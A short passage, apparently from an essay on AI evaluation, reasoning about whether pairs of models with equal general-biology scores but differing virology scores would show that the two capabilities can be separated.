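A company interested in virology could look for similar pairs, such as two models with equal scores in general biology but very different scores in virology. Such a pair would be encouraging evidence that the two capabilities can be separated, particularly if both developers had disclosed their training data. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that they can't be, because few developers may have tried to build a model that was good at one and bad at the other.
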